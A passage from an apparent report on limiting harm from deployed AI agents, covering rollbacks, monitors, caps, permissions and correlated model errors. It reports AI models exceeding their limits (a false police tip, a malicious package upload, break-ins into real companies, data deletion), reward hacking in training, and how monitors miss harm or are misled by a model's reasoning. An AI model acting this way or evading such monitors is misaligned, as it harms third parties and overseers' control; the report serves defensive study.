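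No problem appeared in the days between stages, presumably because orders with the flag only began to arrive when the programme started. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth switched on Power Peg and began to trade without stopping.

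Knight's engineers searched for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven healthy servers. Power Peg was still present on those servers and incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running it too, as the eighth already was. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

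Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight Capital noticed the position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

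The engineers' decision was understandable, because undoing the latest release fixes many faults and the old code had done no harm on those seven servers before 27 July. But the rollback restored the old code without changing the orders, and that combination had run only on the server that was failing. A rollback is therefore a new release, and usually an untested one. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in August 2025, when it removed an old workaround from Claude's servers and exposed a deeper bug.

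Engineers can rehearse a rollback while few people are exposed, by returning the canary group to the old version before they widen the release. They can also carry out a real rollback in stages. If Knight had first uninstalled the code from one server, it would have had two faulty servers instead of eight, and a strong clue to the cause. But a staged rollback leaves most users on the bad version for longer. Disconnecting the system would have worked whatever the cause, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

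### Actions in the outside world

Knight could not return its unwanted shares by reinstalling software, and AI agents can also leave effects that rollback cannot undo. On 18 July 2026, an automated Anthropic test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

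One page about an unsolved murder had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. Claude left the name and contact details blank and submitted the form.

Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police then found the tip, marked as spam, in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

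Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, but in this case the impact was minimal by luck. Going back to an earlier Claude would not have withdrawn the tip, and Anthropic's only remedy was to tell the police. If told on the first evening, the police could have deleted it. If detectives had spent the summer on it, or questioned an innocent person, an explanation in October would have come too late.

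Even a response within an hour can come too late. In another test, which was mistakenly connected to the internet, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry from which Python programmers download software. Android Authority reports that the package was online for about an hour, that 15 systems downloaded and ran it in that time, and that it exposed a security company's credentials. Removing the package prevented further downloads but didn't undo what it had already done on those 15 systems. The company could replace its credentials, but it couldn't take back any data that someone had already read with them.

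### Published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned parameters that let anyone run it on their own machines. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining on X that it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the model, and copies soon reappeared online. A developer can then publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, so exposure in the loss formula never returns to zero.

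Publishing a model in stages can't protect people from versions that are already public. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four sizes between February and November 2019 and looked for misuse along the way. It could have withheld the next size at any point, but it had no way to recall the ones it had already published.

Permanence has an advantage for users, though. A hospital with its own copy of an open model can return to that exact version whenever it likes, whereas customers of a hosted service can do so only while the provider keeps that version running.

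### Memories and finished work

Chatbots and agents increasingly store notes for later use, and rolling back the model does not change those notes. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, including an instruction to send the user's later conversations to an attacker. OpenAI blocked the route used to send the conversations, but a planted memory remained until the user deleted it.

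The online shop could have the same problem without an attacker. Suppose its faulty assistant noted on 2,000 accounts that the customer is exempt from the returns deadline. The restored version reads those notes and keeps approving late returns. To end the fault, the engineers must also find every note the faulty version wrote, which is easy only if the system recorded which version wrote each one.

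Work built on bad output is harder to trace. Anthropic repaired Claude Code in April 2026, but any poor code that customers had accepted during the previous six weeks stayed in their programs. Alenezi recommends keeping lineage records, which link each output to the exact code, data and model that produced it. With such records, a company could warn the people who had received answers from a faulty version, but it couldn't follow an answer that somebody had pasted into a contract or a medical note.

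### When users want the old model back

Users can also resist a change of model, even one meant to help them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, including some who had built their working habits around GPT-4o and others who described losing a companion. Sam Altman announced the next day that paying subscribers would be able to choose it again, and later said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

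This reversal was technically easy because OpenAI still had the old model and could run it alongside the new one. But it suggests that a company may struggle to withdraw a model that people have grown attached to, even when it has good reason to. This is especially awkward when the fault is flattery, since the users most affected may also be the most eager to keep the model. OpenAI avoided much of that problem in April 2025 by reversing the flattering update within days.

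### A reversal inside training

Anthropic achieved a much cleaner reversal in February 2026, while it was still training Claude Mythos Preview. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks in artificial environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff saw signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly. The model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

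Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before it had learned these habits. It also changed the environments. Without that change, the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

This rollback met the conditions that the others lacked. The saved copy was intact, the public wasn't using the model, and the company removed the cause along with the effect. Catching the problem early also reduced the amount of work lost. Anthropic had not detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training, when going back would have meant discarding much more work.

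Three days of training is a small loss if such habits can lead to worse behaviour. To test whether they can, Anthropic deliberately trained another model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward.

The rollback removed particular habits but left the wider problem unsolved. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos Preview itself later exploited a flaw in a university's server when the model couldn't reach a tool it needed.

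### Which actions can a company take back?

Before giving an agent a new tool, engineers can sort the actions it allows into three classes.

- **Reversible:** the company can restore the earlier state by itself, before anyone has relied on the change.
- **Compensable:** it cannot restore the earlier state, but money, a replacement or a correction would leave the people affected about as well off, at a cost the company can estimate and afford.
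- **Irreversible:** neither remedy is available.

Whether an action can be undone depends on time, so engineers should compare how long each remedy stays available with how long they would realistically take to react. The table applies this test to five common actions.

| Action | Remedy | How long the remedy lasts | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a document with a saved history | Restore the previous version | Until somebody acts on the edited text | Reversible |
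| Delete a file that has a 30-day backup | Restore the backup | 30 days | Reversible, then irreversible |
| Pay a customer a refund | Cancel it, ask for it back, or bear the loss | Cancellation ends when the payment goes through | Compensable |
| Send an email | Send a correction | Until the recipient acts on it | Compensable if it contains a mistake, irreversible if it reveals a secret |
| Publish code or data | Remove it from the site | Until the first download | Irreversible |

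A company can still restore a wrongly deleted file if it notices the mistake after five days, which is about how long OpenAI took to deal with the flattering GPT-4o update. After 72 days, the length of the delay in Philadelphia, the backup no longer exists. An action that can fall into two classes, such as sending an email, belongs in the worse one unless the company can control what the agent writes.

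Engineers can sometimes move an action into a safer class. Keeping backups for 90 days instead of 30 would have covered a delay as long as the one in Philadelphia. Gmail's "undo send" holds each message for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough for a person who spots a mistake at once but far too short for a weekly review. Where such a delay is impractical, a company can require approval for irreversible actions.

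The test has to cover the combined effect of many actions as well as each single action. If Knight had bought one batch of shares by mistake, it could have resold them at a small loss. But it made more than 4 million such trades before anyone stopped the system, and the losses nearly destroyed the firm.

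## Which monitors can act before the harm is done?

If a company can't undo an action, it has to stop the action before it takes effect. A blocking monitor holds each output or action until it passes a check. An after-the-fact monitor checks the records later. Some monitors check each action just after it runs and end the task if something looks wrong. Most monitors are language models that read what an agent is doing and judge whether it should be doing it.

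### How much harm comes before the alarm?

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a practice system and find hidden information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

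Anthropic later published an action-by-action account of one run by Claude Opus 4.7. The model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the practice system without success. At action 1816 it turned to a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and attacked its website. Between actions 1841 and 1861 it downloaded the email addresses of all the users, 433 by its own count. It then read their data, and at about action 1911 it deleted a user's account and copied chat histories. It lost access about 50 actions later.

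The table shows what each kind of monitor could have done about the download, assuming that the monitor recognised it as harmful.

| When the monitor acts | Harm done when the alarm comes | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the download runs | Claude has attacked the website but copied no addresses | The download and everything after it |
| Just after the download | Claude has every user's email address | The later reading of user data, the deletion and the copying of chats |
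| On records, weeks or months later | All of it | Only a repetition |

Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the 2,074 actions in this run took an average of about 17 to 59 seconds each. A person alerted at the end of the download would have had roughly 15 to 50 minutes to stop Claude before it deleted the account. That is enough time only if somebody is on duty, whereas a monitor that ends the task automatically doesn't need a person to respond.

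Nobody noticed the incidents until Anthropic's review identified them on 24 July. The earliest of these dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-ins themselves. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

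### What Anthropic changed after July 2026

Anthropic admitted in August that it had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records, after the tests ended. Like a small canary group, a sample can easily miss rare faults. A company that read a random 1% of those 141,006 runs would have about a 6% chance of reading at least one of the six in which Claude broke into real systems. Even a 10% sample would miss all six more than half the time.

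The company has since built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, to watch for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call (the command a model uses to operate other software) before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic added a similar classifier to some of its training environments. It also now asks outside organisations that test its models without the usual cyber safeguards to monitor their tests continuously and end any that go beyond the permitted targets.

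The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, made a similar change after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Ending the whole task after one suspicious action is drastic, but it suits a test because the company can run the test again. Customers will be less willing to accept it, since a false alarm could destroy a night's work.

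### Which monitors would have caught the attacks?

Anthropic checked how several monitors would have responded to the three incidents it found in July. The incidents happened in tests that Anthropic ran without its usual safeguards, to measure what the models could do. Two of the monitors were therefore not used in the tests, though they already protected customers.

| Monitor | When it acts | Opus 4.7 attacks a company's website | Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Research model breaks into a company's application |
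|---|---|---|---|---|
| New monitor for escapes from tests | Before the action | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers on released models | During the session | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | Before the action | 55% of actions blocked, probably enough | 66% blocked, probably enough | 7% blocked, probably too few |
| Offline monitor | On records | Caught, with about 50% of actions flagged | Missed, with about 1% flagged | Caught, but only because the model described the harm |

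The first row is the least informative, because Anthropic built that monitor in response to these incidents. The second is less impressive than it looks, because the instructions described a hacking exercise, which the cyber classifiers are meant to block, so they flagged all three sessions almost immediately. Even when Anthropic gave them only the actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns, including many from before the models had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in such tests because they would stop the tests themselves, along with any attacks.

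Auto mode, which checks Claude Code's actions, had to distinguish permitted hacking from forbidden hacking. It did badly on the research model, whose attack looked much like an ordinary exercise. If each of that model's harmful actions had an independent 7% chance of being blocked, it could take ten of them without a block about half the time.

The offline monitor read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, which made it less effective in one case and more effective in another. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated its actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. The research model had broken into a real company, and eventually acknowledged this and wrote about the harm. The monitor flagged only those passages, and the harm was hard to detect from the actions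 alone.

### How well do live safeguards work in ordinary use?

Auto mode is the best-documented blocking monitor on a released product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it decides whether an action can go ahead:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse.
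2. A fast classifier gives a yes-or-no answer on everything else. Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt, and it wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions.
3. If the fast classifier flags an action, the same model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step. This reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%.
4. Claude learns why its action was blocked and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

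The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations of those actions, so that the explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also judges what a command would do, not only its wording, so if Claude writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program.

The second look in step 3 lets more dangerous actions through. In a test on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, the fast classifier alone missed 6.6%, while the two steps together missed 17%. Because the set was so small, the true miss rate for the two steps together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a piece of work may not want it to overwrite the project's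 shared history.

Tests give very different results depending on how clearly the user has asked for something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two newer tests, one with plainly dangerous commands and the other with artificial attacks by the safety organisation Apollo Research. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a third, which used 128 deliberately varied and often vague requests to do things like cancel a job or delete old files.

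| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions from real sessions, and 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not reported |
| 1,053 showings of plainly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| 128 varied requests | 81% | 19.8% |

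The last row deserves less weight than the others. It comes from a secondhand summary of a test of an older version, and another Claude model, with some human checking, decided which actions in that test were harmful. But the result fits Anthropic's explanation of the misses, and it is a reason not to quote any single miss rate as if it applied everywhere.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as web pages. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on, compared with 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar safeguard. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with no safeguard, or about two in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the test provides little evidence of how much the monitor added.

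Checking each action uses a small amount of extra computing, which Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for in August 2026. Wrong blocks are probably a bigger problem for users. If 0.4% of checks wrongly block an action, and the errors are independent, a task with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, though each one normally leads only to a retry.

The harm that could be avoided is much larger. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

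### Can people approve the dangerous actions instead?

Requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions works badly if the person has to approve everything else too. Users of Claude Code accept 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many users have stopped reading them.

In a coding study, 1,053 testers hired through a research firm had one request in each session replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. The testers were working on a made-up project and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. It is harder to explain the drop in refusals during a session by the low stakes.

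Evidence from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

People pay attention when a question seems to matter. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, but 3% of its requests for permission during the task. So an agent that takes 200 actions, two of them irreversible, should ask a person about those two and let a monitor check the rest. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

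### Stockbrokers must check orders before they leave

Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule has required American brokers to use blocking monitors. Some brokers had been letting large customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Under the rule, a broker's systems must check every order first and reject any that would take the customer past a preset credit limit, that has a price or size that looks like a mistake, or that seems to duplicate others. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

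Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised for breaking this rule. Knight had some checks, but they ran before its faulty server multiplied the orders at the last step before the exchange. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving that part of its system with the orders entering it. Most of the 4 million trades would have looked normal individually, but a running total would quickly have shown that a few customers' orders were producing far more trades than the customers had asked for.

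An AI monitor can fail in the same way if it checks an agent's plan but not the commands that follow, or checks each refund but not their total. Claude Code also checks tasks that one agent passes to another, because the second agent's monitor would otherwise treat the first agent's instructions as the user's own.

Brokers have an easier job in one respect, because a computer can compare an order with a credit limit in a fraction of a second and give a definite answer. Whether a user wanted a file deleted is a matter of judgement, so a monitor will sometimes block an action the user wanted.

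### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose the agents on a large service take 100 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor blocks 90% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would block 90 harmful actions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in 1,100 would be correct. Reviewing every block for five minutes would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

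Now suppose the company screens only the riskiest 100,000 actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If these include all 100 harmful ones, the monitor still stops 90 of them but wrongly blocks only about 100 harmless actions. Nearly half of the blocks are correct, and two reviewers can handle the blocked actions.

The saving depends on choosing the right actions to screen. If the 100,000 actions judged riskiest include only 60 of the harmful ones, the monitor stops 54 and the other 46 go ahead. Something similar happened in the test BestHub describes, where the figures imply that 51 of the 142 harmful actions never reached auto mode's classifier because earlier rules had let them through. Engineers can choose more reliably by what an action can do, using the classes in the previous section, than by guessing which requests look suspicious.

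A company with fewer actions to screen can also use a stricter monitor. Suppose auto mode's published error rates applied to the 100,000 risky actions. Both steps together would miss 17 of the 100 harmful actions and wrongly block about 400 harmless ones. The fast classifier alone would miss about seven and wrongly block about 8,500. Using the classifier alone would therefore stop ten more harmful actions a day but add roughly 8,100 false alarms. That would be worthwhile if each harmful action could wipe out a customer's records, but not if each one cost $50.

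False alarms are also easier to tolerate when they cause little disruption. At auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate, screening all 100 million actions would produce 400,000 wrong blocks a day. No company could have people review them all, but agents could get past most of them by trying another approach. Ending the task and calling a person makes sense only if the monitor rarely goes off or the work is easy to repeat.

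### Failures that nobody trained the monitor to recognise

A monitor can stop an abrupt failure at the first action, which a rollback cannot do. But the monitor has to recognise the failure, and developers train and test monitors mostly on failures they already know about.

A monitor's 90% catch rate is an average over the cases in a test, and a new kind of failure may fall entirely within the 10% it misses. Suppose the online shop's assistant starts to approve 600 improper refunds of $50 each, and a monitor checks every refund before payment. If the monitor missed one in ten at random, the shop would lose about $3,000. But all 600 refunds involve the same new kind of receipt, so the monitor will probably stop nearly all of them or hardly any. If it stops hardly any, the shop loses close to $30,000. The shop can't rely on the average, just as Merton's sellers can't when all their shares jump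 together.

Monitors at AI companies also vary in quality. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which found that their monitors had caught many harmful actions by agents. However, a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model, defeated its monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they need to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and a monitor that read the researcher's notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

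That protection is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AISI's tests of frontier models before release. Many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it warned of the problem in May. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain why. As models get better at predicting text, they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some kinds of training can give them more control over what the written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

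A monitor that reads only actions, as auto mode's classifier does, should be less affected by this change. But it would not have helped much with Anthropic's research model, because the harm was visible only in the model's written reasoning.

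## Which limits hold when no monitor raises an alarm?

A monitor can stop only the failures it detects, but a limit works even if nobody has noticed a problem. For example, an agent that can't pay out more than $50 won't pay out $500, whatever made it misbehave.

Suppose a service handles 100,000 tasks an hour, and 1% of them suddenly start to fail at a cost of $500 each. If the company takes eight hours to stop the failures, it loses $4 million (1,000 failures an hour × $500 × 8 hours). The table shows the loss with various protections. The last column assumes that this kind of failure is new to the monitor, which misses every case.

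| Protection | Loss if the monitor catches 90% | Loss if the monitor catches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $4 million |
| Release to 5% of users | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Blocking monitor | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Cap of $50 per task | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cap and monitor | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| 5% release, cap and monitor | $2,000 | $20,000 |

The monitor and the cap do equally well in the middle column, but the monitor's 90% comes from tests on known failures, whereas the cap works the same way whatever went wrong. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the monitor misses a new failure entirely, the average loss with the monitor alone rises from $400,000 to $760,000, while the average loss with the cap stays at $400,000.

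Keeping the release at 5% works better than either, but only while the company is willing to serve just 5% of its users. After full release, the company needs limits that stay in place.

### Spending and speed

A cap on spending reduces the harm per task in the loss formula, but it also stops agents from finishing larger tasks alone. If 4% of the 100,000 hourly tasks need more than $50, and a person takes five minutes to approve each one, the company needs about 330 people on duty at all times. If only 0.2% do, it needs 17.

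A cap fails if an agent can split a $500 refund into ten payments of $50, or pass parts of the job to other agents. The company therefore has to add up the payments to each customer, using software that can block a payment and that the agent can't change. Knight Capital's limit could not block an order. A cap on money also doesn't prevent harm that involves no payment, such as revealing a password.

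A limit on total spending is cruder. It protects very well against extreme failures but only weakly against moderate ones. Suppose the service normally pays $1 million an hour in proper refunds and stops paying once the hour's total reaches $1.2 million. If a failure adds $500,000 an hour, the service reaches its limit after 48 minutes, having paid $400,000 in improper refunds. The limit prevents only a fifth of the loss, and honest customers have to wait for the next hour. If the failure were 50 times as large, the limit would hold the loss below $1.2 million an hour instead of $25 million.

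Rate limits give people time to interrupt a sudden change in behaviour. Frequent checks could not help the online shop when its assistant sent 600 improper $50 refunds in a single batch. If the payment system sends at most ten refunds a minute, the same batch takes an hour, and a manager who checks after 15 minutes can stop it after $7,500 of the $30,000 has gone out. The limit also delays legitimate refunds on busy days.

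A speed limit on each agent fails when there are many agents. A hundred assistants, each sending ten refunds a minute, would get through the batch in 36 seconds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, AI researchers and others, points out that today's limits on request rates mainly help individual organisations manage their load and do little to contain harmful behaviour that spreads through a large network of agents.

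### Permissions and isolation

Narrow permissions prevent some harms altogether. Trout and colleagues recommend a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three risky things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important internal changes. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page usually needs all three to steal data, because the agent must read the page, have access to the data, and be able to send it out.

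*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar combination, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", and reports that filters recognise about 95% of known attacks of this kind. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would need only 14 attempts for an even chance of success. Removing one of the three permissions blocks this route however many times the attacker tries.

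The shop's refund assistant breaks the rule because it reads receipts that anyone could have forged, looks up customers' orders and pays out money. The shop could let the assistant only recommend refunds and have a simple program pay them. That program would never refund an order twice or send more than the customer paid. A forged receipt might still get a refund on a genuine order, but the loss could not exceed the price of the goods. Many useful jobs are harder to divide, such as that of an email assistant that needs all three permissions because it reads incoming messages, consults private files and replies on its own.

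Permissions also protect less as agents take on more work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had no permission to manage the company's access controls, but staff used it so widely as an autonomous agent that it could still have carried out most of the harmful actions the company was worried about. Anthropic concluded that limiting permissions alone couldn't rule out any of these dangers.

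Network isolation limits which systems an agent can reach. During a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so a program can contact the outside world only through a route that someone has deliberately opened. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data. For the drive, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

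These blocks did not prevent the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, because the misconfigured test environment belonged to another company. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. OpenAI's agents exposed a different weakness that month when they used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed environment.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in the isolation, but some tests need the internet and can't run in isolation.

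### Restricted release

Mythos Preview also had the best-known restricted release so far. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Trout and colleagues. Anthropic released it to a small set of outside customers but not to the general public.

Restricting access reduces exposure, as a 5% stage does, but the company picks the users. Anthropic thought the restriction lowered the risk from outside use enough that it didn't consider that risk further in its risk report. The restriction didn't limit the model's heavy use within Anthropic. The company rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

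A short list of users can also make a rollout look safer than it is. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). These organisations have good reason to look for flaws in their own software before attackers do, but a mistake at a water company can affect everyone it supplies.

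Delaying or restricting a model's release hurts the people who can't use it, as well as the developer. In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warns that such measures could harm its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

The protection is also temporary. Anthropic said in June that many other companies might have comparable models within six to 12 months, and might release them without similar safeguards. A restricted release can give defenders time to repair their software, but it can't stop the same ability from becoming widely available.

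### Copies of one model

Unlike Merton's option seller, a company that runs 1,000 copies of one model can't spread the risk of jumps across them, because the copies have the same parameters and usually the same prompt.

In the example at the start of this section, 1% of tasks failed. If each task had an independent 1% chance of failure, the service would have about 1,000 failures an hour, give or take 31. But suppose the model fails on every task that includes a new kind of receipt, which 1% of customers currently have. The failure rate then depends on how common the receipt is. If a discount website spreads it to half of all customers, the service will have 50,000 failures an hour, costing $25 million. Running more copies of the model would not average this out. The $50 cap would still reduce the cost to $2.5 million an hour.

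### Does a second model help?

Different models make similar mistakes, which limits how much companies can gain by mixing models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so better models will not necessarily fail more independently.

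Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model fails at once, which matters more for safety than how often two do. All 67 models tested, from 21 developers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3%. The models tested on open-ended science questions all failed together on 12.7% of them. A company that checked its models only in pairs would underestimate the chance that they all fail together.

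The same problem weakens a second monitor. If two monitors miss a share *p₁* and *p₂* of harmful actions, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

Two independent monitors that each miss 10% would both miss only 1%, which would cut the $4 million loss to $40,000. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. With those correlations, two monitors from the same family would both miss 4.2%, for a loss of about $170,000, and two from different families would both miss 3.3%, for a loss of about $134,000. A single monitor with the $50 cap reduces the loss to $40,000 without requiring a second, independent monitor.

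Gorbett and colleagues tested models on true-or-false claims, not on agents' actions, so their figures are only illustrative. Pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted a false claim (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family). With another method of reading the models' activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between the models, so a company choosing a second monitor shouldn't accept a much weaker one just because it comes from another developer.

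A second model is much more useful against faults confined to one company. Anthropic's routing fault didn't affect OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's flattering update didn't affect Claude. Most businesses that build applications on these models keep a standby from another provider, according to Trout and colleagues. A standby shortens the reaction time only once somebody has decided to switch, so it protects well against an outage, which software can detect within minutes, but poorly against wrong answers that look normal.

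Splitting tasks evenly between two models limits the loss from a fault in one of them, even when no monitor raises an alarm. In the example, such a fault would cost $2 million instead of $4 million. Faults would happen about twice as often, because either model could develop one, so the average loss over time would be unchanged. The worst losses would be smaller unless both models failed together. The company would also have to write prompts and run tests for two models.

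Standbys can also fail at the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. If the three had equal shares and one failed, the other two would each have to handle 50% more traffic to take on all its customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, so models from different developers may depend on the same data centre.

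### Insurance and reserves

Insurance doesn't directly reduce any term of the loss formula. Like the put option that protected the option seller, it transfers a loss to someone who agreed in advance to bear it. It can reduce losses indirectly, because insurers may charge customers less if they have strong safeguards and refuse to cover those with weak ones. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask about limits on request rates, access controls and whether staff understand the rule of two.

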